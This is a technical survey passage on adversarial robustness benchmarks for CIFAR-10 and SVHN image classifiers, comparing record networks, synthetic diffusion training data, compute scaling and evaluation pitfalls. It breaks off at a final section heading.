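One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on at least one, under the same attack and budget. We can therefore identify dominance without deciding which score matters more. The table compares five CIFAR-10 networks this way, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, modifies a network after training, and the resulting model is the most robust of the 98 in *VanillaBench*.

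| Network | Clean | Robust | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76 | 74.97 | none of these |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60 | 75.28 | none of these |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68 | 73.71 | ViT-L/2 |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 | ViT-L/2 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 (Peng and colleagues) | 93.27 | 71.07 | the first three |

Only the first two remain candidates, whatever a user's priorities are. A ranking by robust accuracy alone would put MeanSparse first and would not show that the vision transformer makes about a third fewer errors on unmodified images. The transformer's inventors reported its scores. Its clean accuracy is higher than any model's in *VanillaBench*, so it can't have been on the leaderboard that *VanillaBench* used.

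Strict dominance gives too much weight to tiny differences. MeanSparse doesn't dominate Bartoldson and colleagues' network, because its clean accuracy is 0.08 points lower. That difference is eight test images, far less than sampling error, and MeanSparse correctly classifies 157 more images under attack. It is reasonable to call this an improvement if the report gives both numbers.

If neither model dominates the other, the next step is to test the older method at other settings. Suppose a new ResNet-18 defence has 83.0% clean accuracy and 49.0% robust accuracy under the attack that Zhang and colleagues used. TRADES at β = 1 scores 87.01% and 44.68%, so neither dominates. But TRADES at β = 3 scores 83.82% and 49.67%, which is better on both measures, so the new defence hasn't improved the trade-off. A fair comparison therefore varies β, or whatever setting controls the trade-off, and plots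 robust accuracy against clean accuracy for both methods.

Some pairs remain undecided even then, and the choice depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $w$ of the images are attacked, a model gets $(1-w)C+wR$ of all images right. Let model A have the higher clean accuracy, by $\Delta C$, and model B the higher robust accuracy, by $\Delta R$. They get equally many images right when

$$w=\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C+\Delta R}.$$

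For the vision transformer and MeanSparse, $\Delta C=2.16$ and $\Delta R=0.31$, so MeanSparse is the better choice only if more than 87% of images are attacked. By the same formula, Bartoldson and colleagues' network gets more images right than an ordinary network with 99.50% clean accuracy and no robustness when more than about 7% of images are attacked.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which is often wrong where attacks matter. An attacker who gets one image past a filter may do more harm than a hundred ordinary mistakes, and may attack more often after finding that it works. *VanillaBench* keeps clean and robust accuracy separate because any single number combining them hides information. A weighted average assumes how common and how harmful attacks are, and a reader who has both scores can make different assumptions.

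## The record on CIFAR-10 since 2017

The best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from 44% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues to about 74% or 75%. The table lists the main steps, along with a few networks that never held the record but help to explain the rise. The scores up to 2020 are from the 2020 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 scores alongside its own. The most recent network is from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026). The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width, so a WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

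| Year | Network | Architecture | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | real, unlabelled | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | Rice and colleagues | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
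| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.11 |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27 | 71.07 |
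| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | modified WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.60 | 75.28 (73.10 under a later attack) |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million synthetic | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| 2026 | Huang and colleagues | ViT-B/2 | 50 million synthetic | 95.13 | 72.03 |

The TRADES score is for a slightly smaller budget of 0.031. The two 2020 scores for Gowal and colleagues come from their own attack, which reduced accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack did (to 65.87% rather than 65.88% for the stronger network).

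Between 2017 and 2020, the robust accuracy of networks trained without extra images rose 13 points, while their clean accuracy fell about two points. Since then both have risen. Wang and colleagues used the same architecture as Gowal and colleagues had in 2020, and no photographs from outside CIFAR-10. Their network still scored 13.6 points higher under attack and 8.0 points higher on clean images.

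### Real images from outside the dataset

In 2019 Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs to the training set and labelled them with an ordinary network's predictions. They reached 59.53% robust accuracy, 6.5 points more than TRADES, with a smaller network and at the full perturbation budget.

Gowal and colleagues' two networks from 2020 show the effect of the extra images more clearly, because both are WideResNet-70-16s. With the extra images, robust accuracy was 8.7 points higher and clean accuracy 5.8 points higher. The images also mattered more than the size of the network. On the same leaderboard, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra images scored 62.76%, 5.6 points more than the WideResNet-70-16 trained without them, although the larger network has over seven times as many parameters.

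This is to be expected if adversarial training is short of data, as Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggested. But suitable photographs aren't available for every task, and comparing two training methods is unfair if only one uses extra images.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often start to lose robust accuracy on the test set partway through training, even though their training loss keeps falling and their clean accuracy stays about the same. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and Rice and colleagues studied it in 2020. Ordinary networks can usually train for a long time without much harm to their test accuracy. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the network still resists PGD on its training images, but less and less of that resistance carries over to new ones.

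The simplest remedy is early stopping. According to Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues set aside the first 1,024 training images as a validation set. After every epoch they attacked these images with 40 steps of PGD, and they kept the weights with the highest robust accuracy. Each image changes the measured accuracy by about 0.1 points, so the check can catch a large decline but is too coarse to choose between epochs that differ by a few tenths of a point. The images have to come from the training set because choosing the best epoch by its test score would inflate that score.

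Rice and colleagues' network scored 53.42%, 9.4 points more than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network and about level with TRADES. Early stopping probably explains part of the gain over the 2017 network, but the newer network is also twice as wide.

Adversarial weight perturbation, another remedy from the same year, shifts the weights in a harmful direction before each training step so that the network learns to stay robust when its weights change a little. It reached 56.17% on the WideResNet-34-10, 3.1 points more than TRADES on the same architecture.

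Most later networks also use weight averaging. During training, the program keeps a second set of weights $\bar\theta$ and updates it as

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\tau\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the current set. The average is the network that the evaluator then tests. With $\tau=0.995$, the value in both Wang and colleagues' and Bartoldson and colleagues' work, an average updated at every step mostly reflects the last 200 steps, or about four epochs at a batch size of 1,024. Averaging smooths out the effect of individual steps, and in Pan's experiments the averaged weights stayed robust while the current ones collapsed. How much it adds to the record scores is unclear, because the record networks combine it with several other changes.

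These refinements seem to help much less than extra data. Huang and colleagues list results for WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images. The best earlier method in their list is IKL, a 2024 variant of the TRADES penalty, which reaches 57.15% robust accuracy, only 4.1 points more than TRADES reached five years before.

### Synthetic images from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a new image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. RobustBench doesn't count these images as extra data if the model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images.

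The synthetic images help even though the generator was trained only on the 50,000 original training images. Wang and colleagues describe them as a learned form of data augmentation, like cropping or flipping an image but with far more variety. In the run that reached 70.69%, the network trained on 100 million images, counting repeats. A fifth were originals and the rest came from a pool of 50 million synthetic images, so each original appeared about 400 times and each synthetic image only once or twice. Without the synthetic images, each original would have appeared 2,000 times.

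Their method for CIFAR-10 has four parts:

- A diffusion model called EDM generates the images. It receives the class as an input, so the label of each image is known.
- For a set of 1 million images, they generate 5 million, score each with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, and keep the top 20% of each class. Larger sets keep everything.
- Every training batch mixes original and synthetic images in a fixed proportion, with 30% originals for the set of 1 million and 20% for larger sets.
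- The network trains with TRADES at β = 5 and weight averaging.

An epoch is always 50,000 images, so a larger synthetic set doesn't make an epoch slower. Generating the images takes additional time.

The main difference from earlier work was the generator. Rebuffi and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues had used DDPM, an older diffusion model. Researchers compare generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses a pretrained network's features to measure how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Lower is better. Without class labels, DDPM has an FID of 3.17 and EDM has one of 1.97, although people can't tell their images apart.

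Wang and colleagues used almost the same training pipeline as Rebuffi and colleagues, so their results can be compared fairly directly. With a WideResNet-28-10, 1 million images and 800 epochs, robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 63.96% and clean accuracy from 87.33% to 91.43%. Even a 400-epoch run reached 63.35%, about the same as the 63.38% Gowal and colleagues got with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. The labels changed along with the image quality. The older generator didn't take the class as an input, so a classifier had to label its images, and some of those labels were probably wrong.

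Bartoldson and colleagues have cleaner evidence on image quality. They varied the number of denoising steps in EDM, and the FID fell from 35.54 with five steps to 14.26 with six and 1.82 with twenty. As the images improved, networks could reach a lower loss with the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues still doubt that quality is the most important factor. They point to earlier work in which synthetic images were easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that this may contribute to the benefit. Nobody seems to have separated the two explanations yet.

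The effect of using more images is also hard to separate from the effect of training longer, because developers usually increase both. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.54% with 1 million images and 400 epochs, 67.92% with 5 million images and 800 epochs, and 70.69% with 50 million images and 2,000 epochs. Their WideResNet-28-10 scored 67.17% with 50 million images and 1,600 epochs, and 67.31% with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs. These last two scores are practically the same, since five repeated runs of a smaller experiment had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. So 20 million images may be about enough for a network of that size.

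Wu and colleagues varied the proportion of synthetic images while training a ViT-B/2, a vision transformer, for 1,000 epochs. These scores are for 40-step PGD, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack:

| Share of synthetic images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 10% | 88.89 | 62.63 |
| 50% | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 90% | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100% | 94.41 | 73.56 |

The last row is the most surprising because that network was trained without any original CIFAR-10 images, yet scored only 0.21 points below the best mixture. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network entirely on synthetic images, and it scored 93.27% on clean images and 71.7% under AutoAttack, slightly better than Peng and colleagues' network. Once a good generator has been trained on the original images, using them to train the classifier as well adds little.

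Synthetic images also largely solve overfitting. Wang and colleagues report that EDM images eliminate robust overfitting, and Wu and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 epochs without early stopping and tested the final weights. If that is right, other remedies for overfitting should add less once synthetic images are in use. IKL's results are consistent with this, since it gained 1.88 points on a WideResNet-34-10 without synthetic images but only 0.44 on a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million of them.

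### Larger networks

Four groups trained both a WideResNet-28-10, with 36 million parameters, and a WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million, on the same number of synthetic images and for the same number of epochs. Their AutoAttack scores were:

| Training | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 1 million images | 60.73 | 64.20 | 3.47 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 100 million images | 63.38 | 66.11 | 2.73 |
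| Pang and colleagues, 1 million images | 61.51 | 63.74 | 2.23 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1 million images | 63.35 | 65.54 | 2.19 |

Making the network more than seven times as large raised robust accuracy by only 2 to 3.5 points and clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

Changing the network's design has helped less. Peng and colleagues modified the WideResNet-70-16, kept the 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, and gained 0.38 points. With a run-to-run standard deviation of around 0.12, that is probably a real improvement, though the comparison uses only one network of each kind. The gain also seems specific to the leaderboard's budget. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the two networks tie at 89.71% with a budget of 2/255, and Peng and colleagues' network is 1.07 points worse against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5.

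### Choosing network and data size for a compute budget

A larger network takes more computation per image, so a developer with a fixed budget has to train it on fewer images. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how to divide the budget, using a method that researchers had developed for language models. They first trained eight WideResNets, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images each, and then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With different letters for the exponents, it is

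$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B}{D^{q}}+E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, but $E$ remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the FID of the images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted that dependence on three sets of images of different quality, and the formula then predicted the losses well for two sets not used in the fit.

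The cost of training, in floating-point operations, is

$$C\approx 7822\,ND.$$

The usual factor for a language model is 6, with $D$ counted in words or parts of words. The factor is much larger here because a convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and because adversarial training computes an attack on each image before training on it.

For a fixed $C$, a larger $N$ means a smaller $D$. Substituting $D=C/(7822N)$ into the loss and setting the derivative to zero gives

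$$\frac{pA}{N^{p}}=\frac{qB}{D^{q}}.$$

At the best split, making the network 1% larger would therefore lower the loss by as much as adding 1% more images. If the network is bigger than this, the developer would do better to spend some of its computation on images. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

$$N^*\propto C^{\,q/(p+q)},\qquad D^*\propto C^{\,p/(p+q)}.$$

For good synthetic images, the exponents were 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the number of training images. With ten times the budget, the best network is therefore about 3.0 times as large and trains on about 3.3 times as many images. The split depends on image quality. For the worst images, with an FID of 35.54, a simpler fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27. The network should then grow 5.4 times and the data only 1.9 times, presumably because adding poor images helps less.

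Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the results in three ways. The fits gave somewhat different recommended sizes, but all three implied that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the computation used to train it. That network had 267 million parameters and processed 100 million images during training. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters can process about 340 million.

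They trained such a network, a WideResNet-82-8, on roughly that budget. It scored 71.59% under AutoAttack and 93.11% on unmodified images, compared with 70.69% and 93.25% for Wang and colleagues' network. It is less than a third the size of Wang and colleagues' network and takes less than a third of the compute to run. Not all of the gain in robust accuracy comes from the better split, because the smaller network also had better synthetic images, with an FID of 1.65 compared with 1.82.

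The WideResNet-94-16 that set the record of 73.71% was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images and the CIFAR-10 training set. This took over $10^{21}$ operations, about five times as many as the formula gives for Wang and colleagues' network, and raised the score 2.1 points above that of the WideResNet-82-8.

According to the fitted formula, a network half the best size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation. That is a good trade for a developer who plans to run the network often.

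### Vision transformers

Until 2024 every record network in the table was a WideResNet or a modified one. Vision transformers had done worse on CIFAR-10 because they overfit small datasets, but with enough synthetic images this is no longer much of a problem. In their comparison, published in 2025, Wu and colleagues used the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had released:

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
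|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

With the same images and epochs, the ViT-B/2 beats the WideResNet-70-16 on both scores, has a third of the parameters and needs 44% less computation per image. But Wu and colleagues trained the transformer with a different β, more label smoothing (which makes the target labels less certain) and the Lion optimizer. Lion was essential for the transformer, which reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with the optimizer normally used for WideResNets. However, Lion doesn't explain the transformer's lead, because a WideResNet-28-10 trained with it gained just 0.11 points.

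The table also supports the lesson about compute budgets. At the training speeds Wu and colleagues report, 6,000 epochs of the ViT-B/2 take about 8 hours on their hardware, and 2,000 epochs of the ViT-L/2 take 8.5 hours. The smaller network, trained for more epochs, did slightly better on both scores. The final run of 10,000 epochs would take about 43 hours at the reported speed, on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors.

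That run gave 74.97% in the paper's main results and 74.94% in a more detailed table, a difference of three test images. Both figures are more than a percentage point above Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%. Each network was trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats, but the transformer had a sixth as many different synthetic images, and their quality was slightly lower. Wu and colleagues expect that the transformer would do better with Bartoldson and colleagues' images, which weren't public when Wu's group wrote the paper.

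### The state of the record in late 2026

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, found no leaderboard entry later than 2024 among its 98 networks for this budget. It still ranks MeanSparse first because it uses AutoAttack scores. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, RobustBench instead ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has found, which puts Bartoldson and colleagues' network first with 73.71%. MeanSparse is second because APGD combined with BPDA, the technique for getting around steps that block the gradient, lowers its score from 75.28% to 73.10%. This is below the score of the network it modifies, so MeanSparse may not hold the record.

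No adversarially trained network from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a reported score above 75.28%. The vision transformer comes closest, at 74.97%, but that score is self-reported and the network isn't on the leaderboard.

Recent work has looked for other ways to use diffusion models. Huang and colleagues use the model's internal features as well as its images. During training, the classifier sees an attacked image, while a frozen diffusion model sees the unattacked version with a little noise added. A small extra network translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's format, and a new term in the loss rewards similarity between the two:

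$$L=L_{\text{TRADES}}-1.2\,\cos\big(g(h_{\text{classifier}}),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}\big).$$

Here $h$ stands for the features and $g$ for the extra network. The classifier doesn't need the diffusion model after training, so it runs as fast as before and is just as easy to attack using its gradients.

The method helped in every CIFAR-10 setting tested. On the ViT-B/2 with 50 million synthetic images and 2,000 epochs, it raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. Wu and colleagues had reached 72.52% robust accuracy with the same architecture and without the method, but they trained for three times as many epochs. The method's gain in robust accuracy is therefore smaller than the gain from much longer training, and it would be useful to know whether combining the two would add their gains together.

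Huang and colleagues also tested whether any network trained on noisy images would work as a guide. They trained a network with the diffusion model's architecture to classify noisy images. For a WideResNet-28-10 with 1 million synthetic images, robust accuracy was 62.62% with the classifier's features, compared with 64.09% with the diffusion model's features and 63.35% with no guide. Learning to generate images therefore seems to produce useful features that learning to classify noisy images does not.

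### The ℓ2 record

For ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, the best AutoAttack accuracy in late 2020 was 80.53% with extra photographs and 74.50% without. Wang and colleagues' synthetic images raised the best accuracy to 84.86% in 2023 (some later papers give 84.97%), with 95.54% clean accuracy. The highest score in *VanillaBench* is 87.28%, for a MeanSparse network with 95.51% clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 scored 86.06%, with 97.00% clean accuracy. These networks were trained against ℓ2 attacks, which makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues' ℓ∞ network has the same architecture as their ℓ2 one but scores only 69.78% under the ℓ2 attack.

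## Results on SVHN and how to compare them

RobustBench ranks defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but has no leaderboard for SVHN, so SVHN results have to be gathered from individual papers. Many of these scores can't be compared directly because the papers use different budgets, attacks and training images. Wang and colleagues published the best comparable result in 2023, with 64.01% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 95.56% clean accuracy.

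### Converting the budgets

Early papers on SVHN used different budgets. In 2018, Chang and colleagues trained and attacked their networks at 24/255. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019) used 0.05. Later papers mostly use 8/255.

Software often rescales pixel values before the network receives them. On a scale of width $W$, a budget of $\varepsilon$ allows a change of $255\,\varepsilon/W$ pixel levels. Wang and Yu rescale the pixels to between −1 and 1, but they state their budget of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, so $W = 1$ and the budget is 12.75 levels, about 1.6 times the usual 8.

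Chang and colleagues also rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, and they don't say which scale their budget of 24/255 refers to. It would be 24 levels if it refers to the original scale, but only 12 if it refers to the rescaled one. They describe dividing each image by its own standard deviation as well. Taken literally, that makes the budget depend on the image, and it would be under 5 levels for an image with a standard deviation of 50 levels. The attack may have been three times as large as the usual one, or smaller than the usual one.

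Even when the budget is converted correctly, a score measured at one budget can't be converted to a score at another. An adversarial image that a network misclassifies at 8 levels is also allowed at 12.75, so a score measured at 8 is an upper bound on robust accuracy at 12.75. The 37.97% that Wang and Yu measured at 12.75 is an upper bound on robust accuracy at that budget, but the true robust accuracy at 8 may be higher or lower than 37.97%.

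### Scores that cannot be ranked

The two early papers also used unusual training methods. Chang and colleagues wanted a substitute that takes less computation than many-step adversarial training. Their method, e2SAD, takes one FGSM step and then a second step that changes the network's class probabilities as much as possible. Wang and Yu trained a second network, in competition with the classifier, to produce the changes to the images. They also added 80,000 images from SVHN's "extra" set, which more than doubled the training data.

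Two later papers tested at 8/255 but used PGD for their main SVHN results. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) replaced the attack in adversarial training with a penalty derived from a second-order approximation of the loss. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) kept adversarial training but made the network weaken internal features that count against its likely answers.

| Source and method | Budget in levels | Network | Extra images | Attack | Clean | Robust |
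|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, e2SAD | unclear | 3 convolutional layers | none | iterative FGSM, 10 steps | 92.36 | 33.28 |
| Wang and Yu | 12.75 | ResNet-18 | 80,000 | PGD, 10 steps | 96.34 | 37.97 |
| Ma and colleagues, TRADES | 8 | ResNet-10 | none stated | PGD, 1,000 steps | 84.48 | 48.05 |
| Ma and colleagues, SOAR | 8 | ResNet-10 | none stated | PGD, 1,000 steps | 91.23 | 56.38 |
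| Yan and colleagues, adversarial training | 8 | ResNet-18 | none stated | PGD, 100 steps | 93.72 | 45.81 |
| Yan and colleagues, CIFS | 8 | ResNet-18 | none stated | PGD, 100 steps | 93.94 | 47.49 |

Some of these numbers are questionable even before they are compared with others. The e2SAD network's accuracy was 33.28% under ten attack steps, 40.20% under twenty and 38.68% under thirty. The longer attacks should have lowered accuracy at least as much as the shortest, so the table uses the lowest figure. At thirty steps, e2SAD seems to beat many-step adversarial training by 7.2 points, but the lead is 1.8 points if each network is judged by its lowest score.

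Wang and Yu's network scored 91.51% under FGSM and 37.97% under ten-step PGD. Because the difference between one step and ten is so large, a longer attack would probably have lowered the score further.

SOAR has the highest robust accuracy in the table, but that result is doubtful. On CIFAR-10, a SOAR network scored 54.69% under 1,000 steps of PGD but only 18.25% under targeted APGD. Ma and colleagues suggest that the method may overfit to attacks that use the cross-entropy loss, or may partly mask its gradients. On SVHN they also tried SimBA, a black-box attack that queries the network, and SOAR scored 64.20%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the CIFAR-10 network that fell to 18.25% under targeted APGD scored 68.57% under SimBA.

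The ResNet-18s of Yan and colleagues would probably have robust accuracy in the low forties under AutoAttack, which usually lowers accuracy a few points more than PGD does. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robust training methods, lists larger networks with robust accuracy in a similar range. A WideResNet trained with TRADES has 93.52% clean accuracy and 47.08% under the strongest attack listed. One trained with MART, which treats misclassified training images differently from the rest, has 94.15% and 42.16%.

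### The AutoAttack series at 8/255

Wang and colleagues collected the most useful set of SVHN results. All five networks in it are WideResNet-28-10s, and all the robust accuracies are against AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Generated images | Originals in each batch | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | none | 100% | 400 | 92.87 | 56.83 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million | 40% | 800 | 94.15 | 60.90 |
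| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million | 40% | 800 | 94.39 | 61.09 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 million | 20% | 800 | 95.19 | 61.85 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 20% | 1,600 | 95.56 | 64.01 |

The record is 2.92 points above the result of Rebuffi and colleagues. Only 0.76 of those points came with the switch to the newer diffusion model's images, with the number of images and epochs unchanged. The share of original images in each batch also changed, so the switch may not explain all of that gain. The other 2.16 points came with fifty times as many images, twice as many epochs and a larger batch size.

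Gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little on SVHN. Rebuffi and colleagues lead Gowal and colleagues by 0.19 points, or about 49 of the 26,032 test images, while a test set of this size gives a standard error of about 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues measured the variation between training runs only on CIFAR-10. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) compares a new adversarial loss with TRADES and reports the mean and standard deviation over three runs for each, which is better practice. The new loss had higher clean and robust accuracy in every setting.

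Copying scores from other papers can also introduce errors. Dou and colleagues list the network of Rebuffi and colleagues at 94.34% clean and 60.90% robust accuracy instead of 94.39% and 61.09%. Without a leaderboard, nobody corrects such differences.

The highest published AutoAttack score on SVHN for an adversarially trained network seems to be 64.01%, but a better result could easily have gone unnoticed. That score comes from a fairly small network. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues scored 3.5 points higher than their WideResNet-28-10 with the same 50 million images, though it also trained for 400 more epochs. They list no SVHN result for the larger network. Someone with enough computing power could probably beat 64.01% without a new method.

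### Purification scores

In 2026, Dou and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results on SVHN for their purifier, which changes each image before an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 classifies it. They tested versions built on two masked reconstruction models, one a plain autoencoder (MAE) and the other a diffusion model (MaskDiT), with and without fine-tuning on a classification loss. The table gives their results at 8/255 under two attacks, the first of which is PGD with 200 steps and gradients averaged over 20 random draws.

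| Purifier | Clean | PGD with averaging | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 94.54 | 27.59 | 47.03 |
| MaskDiT | 94.91 | 46.57 | 64.15 |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 94.47 | 39.15 | 50.03 |
| MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 95.39 | 55.90 | 66.12 |

The purifier's 66.12% under AutoAttack is above the record, but its accuracy falls to 55.90% under the other attack. Results from the two attacks differ by 10 to 19 points for all four versions, and Dou and colleagues themselves say that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences. They also compare against the 61.85% network of Wang and colleagues, not the 64.01% one.

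The 55.90% can't go in the AutoAttack column either, because it was measured with a different attack. On the record network, that attack would reduce to ordinary PGD with 200 steps, because the network has no random component and averaging over draws would change nothing. This is usually weaker than AutoAttack, so the network would probably classify at least 64% of the images correctly, about 8 points more than the best purifier.

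Among purifiers, 55.90% is a clear improvement. Under the same attack, DiffPure scored 39.70% and ADBM, a 2025 method, scored 47.90%.

These scores come from 512 randomly chosen test images, about 2% of the test set, averaged over five random seeds. One sample of that size has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The small sample is understandable, because the attack sends each image through the purifier 4,000 times. Dou and colleagues report that their best purifier takes about 30 seconds for a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, which are the same size as SVHN's. At that speed, the attack would take about 22 days on one graphics processor for 512 images and about three years for the full SVHN test set, not counting the backward passes.

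### Training that fails to start

Networks adversarially trained on SVHN sometimes learn nothing. When Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-10 on images perturbed by ten-step PGD, it did no better than a network with random weights, even on unmodified digits. They cite a 2018 paper by Cai and colleagues in which the training accuracy of a ResNet-50 did not improve for a long time. Both groups suspected that the networks were too small.

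Network size can't be the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues used the same kind of training on a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than a ResNet-50, and reached 93.72% clean accuracy. Chang and colleagues used a network with only three convolutional layers, and it still learned from ten-step attacks.

The difference may lie in how much the network learns from unmodified images. Chang and colleagues gave them 60% of the weight in the loss. TRADES, which also has a term for unmodified images, worked on the same ResNet-10 that had failed under plain adversarial training. If a network is trained only on attacked images from the start, it may find no pattern that survives the attack, and the easiest way to lower the loss is then to predict the same class for every image. Doing so lowers the loss more on SVHN, where the digit 1 is so common, than on CIFAR-10.

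The training settings may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues largely reused the settings that had worked on CIFAR-10, and they had removed batch normalization, a common component that keeps a network's internal values in a stable range. The same network learned on CIFAR-10 without it, so its absence alone doesn't explain the failure.

There are several ways to get training started:

- **Warm-up.** *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) increases the attack's step size gradually, over the first ten epochs for many-step training and the first five for one-step training.
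- **A lower learning rate.** Wang and Yu started at 0.01 on SVHN and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with the same classifier.
- **A term for unmodified images**, as in TRADES.
- **Starting from an ordinary network.** SOAR continues the training of a network that can already read unmodified digits.

A developer can easily recognize a failed run by monitoring both clean and robust accuracy. If the two are equal and close to 20%, the network is almost certainly predicting "1" for every image.

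Overfitting can also set in late in training, and Ma and colleagues stopped SOAR at epoch 130 on SVHN to avoid catastrophic overfitting. Yan and colleagues report scores from the last epoch, which can understate a method that overfits. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 50.64% under 20-step PGD at its best epoch and 46.62% at its last, while CIFS lost very little accuracy between the two. Part of CIFS's 1.68-point lead on SVHN may therefore come from reducing overfitting, which early stopping would also do.

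### Other differences from CIFAR-10

Training code for CIFAR-10 usually mirrors half of the images at random, because objects such as horses remain recognizable when mirrored. SVHN contains digits, and a mirrored 3 is no longer a 3, while a mirrored 2 looks a little like a 5. Ma and colleagues still mirrored their SVHN training images, so their network had to learn shapes that never occur in the test set. This seems to have done limited damage to clean accuracy, as their ordinary network reached 94.93%. Wang and Yu mirrored images on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN.

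They also left out random shifts. On SVHN, large shifts are risky because many images show parts of neighbouring digits. A crop centred on the 1 in house number 217 may also contain half of the 2 and half of the 7, and only the 1's central position shows that it is the correct label. Shifting the image makes position a less reliable guide to the label.

No row in the AutoAttack table above lists the "extra" set, so the table doesn't show how its 531,131 real digits would compare with a million generated ones. A future result that uses the set would need its own row. The extra digits might help less than their number suggests, because they are easier than the ordinary training images.

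SVHN's unequal class sizes affect average robust accuracy. Suppose a network's robust accuracy is 10 points higher on the digit 1 than on every other digit. Its SVHN score is then 2 points above its accuracy on the other nine digits, compared with 1 point if the classes were equal in size. Real differences between classes can be much larger. On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that correctly classified 69.0% of automobiles under 20-step PGD but only 16.7% of cats. An SVHN paper can avoid the problem by also reporting the average of the ten class accuracies.

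### Why robust accuracy is no higher than on CIFAR-10

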